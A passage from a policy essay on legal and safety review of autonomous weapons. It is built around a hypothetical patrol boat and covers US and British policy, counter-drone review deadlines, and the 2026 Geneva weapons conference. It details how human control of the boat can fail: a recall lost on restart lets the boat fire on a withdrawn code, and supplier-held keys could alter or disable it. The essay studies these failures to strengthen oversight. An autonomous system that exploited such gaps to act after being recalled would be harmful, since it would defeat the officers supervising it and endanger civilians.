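| Fire at a vessel that has attacked a coastguard launch | Very probably yes | The boat attacks a ship instead of intercepting an incoming weapon |

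For the case in the second row, a service cannot avoid senior review under the directive by locking the autonomous mode and promising to keep the code in a safe.

The fifth row is a weakness. The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels covers attacks on "materiel" and, unlike the rule for crewed ships, does not require the incoming attack to be sudden or massive. A lawyer could argue that it lets the boat defend itself by killing a missile boat's crew, even if no senior official has reviewed the weapon. But the exemption also requires supervision, which the directive defines as the ability to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable. An officer who loses contact with the boat for half an hour at a time cannot do that, so the argument should fail.

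Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. An officer who wants to use a missile-defence gun to hunt ships needs that approval, and may not simply send the gun a wider code. The reviewer should check whether the system that issues codes would block such a code, or whether only the rules forbid it.

In cases of urgent military need, any of four senior officials (the three under secretaries and the vice chairman) may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive sets no expiry date for waivers and does not require anyone to tell Congress about them. A waiver for the patrol boat could therefore last for years, even though the boat's permission to fire lasts only four hours. Adding an expiry date and requiring a full review before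 any renewal would be an easy improvement.

### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. He gave the order in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which was meant to speed up the use of AI in national security. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. In March the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, listed the January 2023 version as the latest, and that version is still the best public guide. An unpublished update may exist, and the memorandum was to have a classified annex.

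The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for AI that is reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The updated directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update could make the senior review shorter or stricter.

The national security agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge. Suppose the patrol boat's manufacturer kept a key that let it install updates from its own offices. The manufacturer could then change the rules for firing, or switch the boat off during a payment dispute. A reviewer should ask for a list of everyone who holds a key of any kind, including suppliers.

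Others want the update to widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should now cover the software that combines sensor reports, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone itself. Tan also wants the definitions updated, but not overhauled. Widening them would bring in systems that a review of drones and guns would miss, such as those that recommend targets to people, as Israel's Lavender did. It would also give the same few officials much more to review.

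The update could also fill a gap in targeting policy. The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

### The British approach

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews required by Article 36. In November 2024 the ministry added a policy on AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which applies to all AI, from office software to weapons. It requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of a system throughout its life.

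The British policy applies to systems that contain AI, while the American senior review depends on whether a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. A ship's gun that follows simple if-then rules counts as an autonomous weapon under American policy but may contain nothing that the British policy would count as AI. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve falls under the British policy but outside the American senior review, a gap that CSIS wants to close.

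Both review approaches can miss a code system. The chip that checks the patrol boat's codes could be overlooked because it contains no AI and doesn't fire at anything, but if it fails, every other limit fails too. Under either approach, reviewers should treat the chip, the keys and the officer's device as parts of the weapon.

### Approval for one night's operation

A weapon that has passed every earlier review may still be unsuitable for a particular operation. The American directive requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and operator training. The CEBRI article points out that the officials who review a weapon before development consider human judgement only in its "envisioned" uses, and forces may later use it in others.

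The officer who approves the patrol should compare the planned limits with the conditions in the test report. If the boat has passed its tests only in waves below two metres, a forecast of three-metre waves is a reason to keep the gun locked. The shore computer could do part of this comparison automatically and withhold the firing code when conditions fall outside those tested.

A commander may have good reason to override that refusal, for instance if a landing has begun and no crewed ship is near. Someone more senior than the officer requesting the override should have to approve it, and it should expire when the patrol ends. Otherwise an exception made in an emergency will become the normal setting.

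### After an incident or a software change

The directive requires the military services to keep collecting data after they field a weapon, as the Pentagon's testing office directs. Testers must check that a software change has not damaged any critical safety feature. Each new operating state needs its own tests, and testers may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system if there is a change in how it can move between states.

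Suppose engineers change one line of the patrol boat's software so that it regains permission to follow vessels after one second of clean signal instead of ten. The gun, the sensors and the list of permissions stay the same. But the boat can now switch between two states under new conditions, so the old tests of that switch no longer count.

This rule conflicts with the requirement that engineers be able to correct a weapon quickly. In a war, they might repair a dangerous fault in a day but need two weeks to test the repair. Codes let the navy stop issuing permission to fire at vessels during the tests, while the boats go on reporting what they see. The navy would then be without those guns for two weeks. If it cannot accept that, it should at least choose openly between the known fault and the untested repair.

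Small software changes can add up, as the changes to the limits did over the thirteen nights in the strait. An altered weapon needs a new senior review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Because the comparison is with the approved version, ten updates that each let the boat fire from 5 per cent further away count as an increase of 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). The directive does not define "substantially", so a service could argue that 63 per cent was within the original approval. Officials could prevent this argument by writing down, when they first approve the weapon, how much change requires a new review.

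After an incident, investigators should start with the permission state when the weapon fired and work backwards through each change that led to it. For each change, they need to know who or what caused it, what evidence supported it, and whether the same change had happened before without harm. A boat that has wrongly regained permission 30 times has had 30 incidents, even if it fired only once. Reviewers can apply the tests for concealment to the same records.

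### Ten days for the lawyers

The Pentagon has been trying to shorten some of these reviews. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on weapons that bring down hostile drones. Legal reviews under the memorandum should generally take no more than 10 days once the necessary information arrives, according to a Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

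The memorandum also lets officials grant interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov adds that if one service has already cleared a piece of equipment, other services must use its paperwork. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the weapon is not released by default, but the requester notifies the secretary's office.

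There is a good case for speed. Unauthorised drones have been appearing over American military bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms, and a base commander waiting for a permit cannot stop them. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Repeating an identical safety review in each service makes nobody safer. Shooting at a drone also puts fewer lives at risk than shooting at a ship, although debris falls and jamming can affect other aircraft.

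The incentives are more worrying than the deadlines. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth, in a corrected version of the memorandum dated 5 November, told officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser to the task force, which is responsible for getting counter-drone weapons into use.

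Recording the danger of delay is fair, since delay can kill people. But an official who has to justify every refusal and no approvals will learn to approve. The Pentagon could correct this by also recording each approval as a "risk of action", with the signatory's name and a short reason.

Ten days can be enough for a lawyer who already has the test results, but not for producing them. At 200 realistic encounters a day, testers would need 15 days to complete the 3,000 encounters without a wrongful shot that support a claim of fewer than one in 1,000. The ten days start only when the necessary information arrives, so it matters a great deal whether the lawyer is free to call a file incomplete.

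The September memorandum concerns only counter-drone weapons and does not change the rules on operational use. The patrol boat's machine gun might count as a counter-drone weapon if the boat used it against drones. Approval for that use should not extend to shooting at vessels, because the memorandum bans repeat reviews only when the use is the same. A reviewer should make sure that the boat has separate codes for firing at drones and firing at vessels.

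### A command built for speed

Two days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the services traditionally buy and develop weapons. The new command would also have "service-like authorities", so one organisation might help acquire autonomous weapons and press the rest of the military to adopt them quickly.

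Creating the Autonomous Warfare Command requires an act of Congress and other reforms. An internal memo of 30 November sets targets of 7 January for a commander nominee and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. If Congress does not legislate, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

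A single command could improve review. The military's drone efforts are scattered, and one headquarters could keep a common record of failures, so that the Navy would learn within days of a fault found on an Army drone. It could also set one standard for codes. But its officers would have a conflict of interest, because they would be judging weapons that it was their mission to adopt quickly. The memo describes that mission partly as "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The 2023 directive assigns approvals to officials outside any combatant command, and the update should do the same.

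### What the Geneva conference decided

Countries reviewing their own weapons can reach different conclusions about the same boat. Treaty supporters hoped that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would narrow those differences. Its review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News.

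*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened over the week. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. By Friday night the "protocol" had become an "instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three they were gone.

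Russia's delegation reportedly told others that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Løvold, who openly favours a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States both got what they wanted, since either can veto a later move towards binding rules. His account is much more specific about Russian objections than about American ones. The United States has long preferred its own standard of appropriate human judgement to a fixed international requirement of human control.

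Treaty supporters were divided over the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one agreed by the end of 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned that delay puts civilians at risk while armed forces already use the technology. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

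Some supporters now want to move negotiations to a forum that does not require consensus, as states did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise fail to include the states with the most advanced ones, though it might still influence what their allies are willing to buy.

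The expert group will start from its earlier work. Its 2023 report asked states, where necessary, to limit a weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to fit munitions with self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms where appropriate. In September 2026 the group adopted a further report, which Løvold says the United States and Russia heavily watered down.

The ICRC wants far stricter rules, which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. All other autonomous weapons could be used only where civilians are absent, with effective supervision and a way to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Under those rules, the patrol boat could not fire at vessels autonomously, even with an authorisation code, because ferries pass through its patrol area every day.

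Whether the instrument is binding affects ordinary weapons reviews. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to check a new weapon against every rule of international law that applies to that state. If a binding protocol required a working recall, lawyers in each state that had joined both treaties would have to ask for proof that the recall worked. If the text were voluntary, they could still recommend asking for proof, but ministers could ignore the advice.

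### A one-page review of the patrol boat

Suppose the coastal state asks a reviewer from outside the navy to examine the boat before it returns to the strait. The boat and the reviewer's findings are hypothetical.

| Question | Evidence that would satisfy the reviewer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the widest permission that any code can unlock lawful here? | A legal review of that permission | Yes, since engineers removed the weapons-free setting |
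| 2. Can anyone except the officers create a firing code? | A list of every key and an inspection of the boat | No |
| 3. Does every permission end when it should? | Tests with false clocks, late messages and broken links | No: one shot on a withdrawn code in 400 recalls |
| 4. How often does the boat mistake innocent vessels for targets? | Thousands of runs with local ferries, at night and in rain | Rarely in clear weather, too often in heavy rain |
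| 5. Can the officer refuse bad requests at the busiest time? | Planted requests with known answers | Yes, with up to three boats |
| 6. Could anything it does without a code look like an attack? | A recording of its approach from another ship | Yes, it rushes at warships to identify them |
| 7. Can another crew contact it and understand its signals? | A trial with sailors who have had no briefing | Only while the link is up |
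| 8. Can an outsider trace each change to the limits? | A copy of the log, held outside the navy | Yes |

The navy can deal with most of the bad findings by restricting what the boat may do. It can withhold firing codes in heavy rain and forbid the boat to approach a warship at speed. A recorded message will not replace an officer when the link is down, but the boat can keep further from other vessels until the link returns.

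The third finding should stop deployment. In 400 simulated recalls, testers made the links fail at different moments. In one, the boat received recall number 42 by satellite and restarted. It then accepted permission number 41, which arrived late over the slow radio, and fired. The engineers had saved permission numbers in permanent memory but forgotten to save recall numbers.

At one failure in 400 recalls, a boat recalled once a week would show the fault about once in eight years, but a fleet of 50 such boats would show it about every eight weeks. The admiral might reply that most human crews would do worse. However, an adversary who discovered the fault could also cause it on purpose, by delaying the radio message and forcing a restart. The navy can tolerate a low rate of mistaken identity because other limits may still save the ferry, but when a boat fires using a withdrawn code, the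 officer has already tried to stop it and has no other way to do so.

Another 400 runs without a failure after the repair would show only that the failure rate was probably below 0.75 per cent, which is not enough. The reviewer should also inspect the corrected software, confirm that the boat saves the recall before doing anything else, and have the testers repeat every change of permission that involves a restart. Until these checks are complete, the boat can patrol with its weapons physically disconnected and report what its sensors detect.
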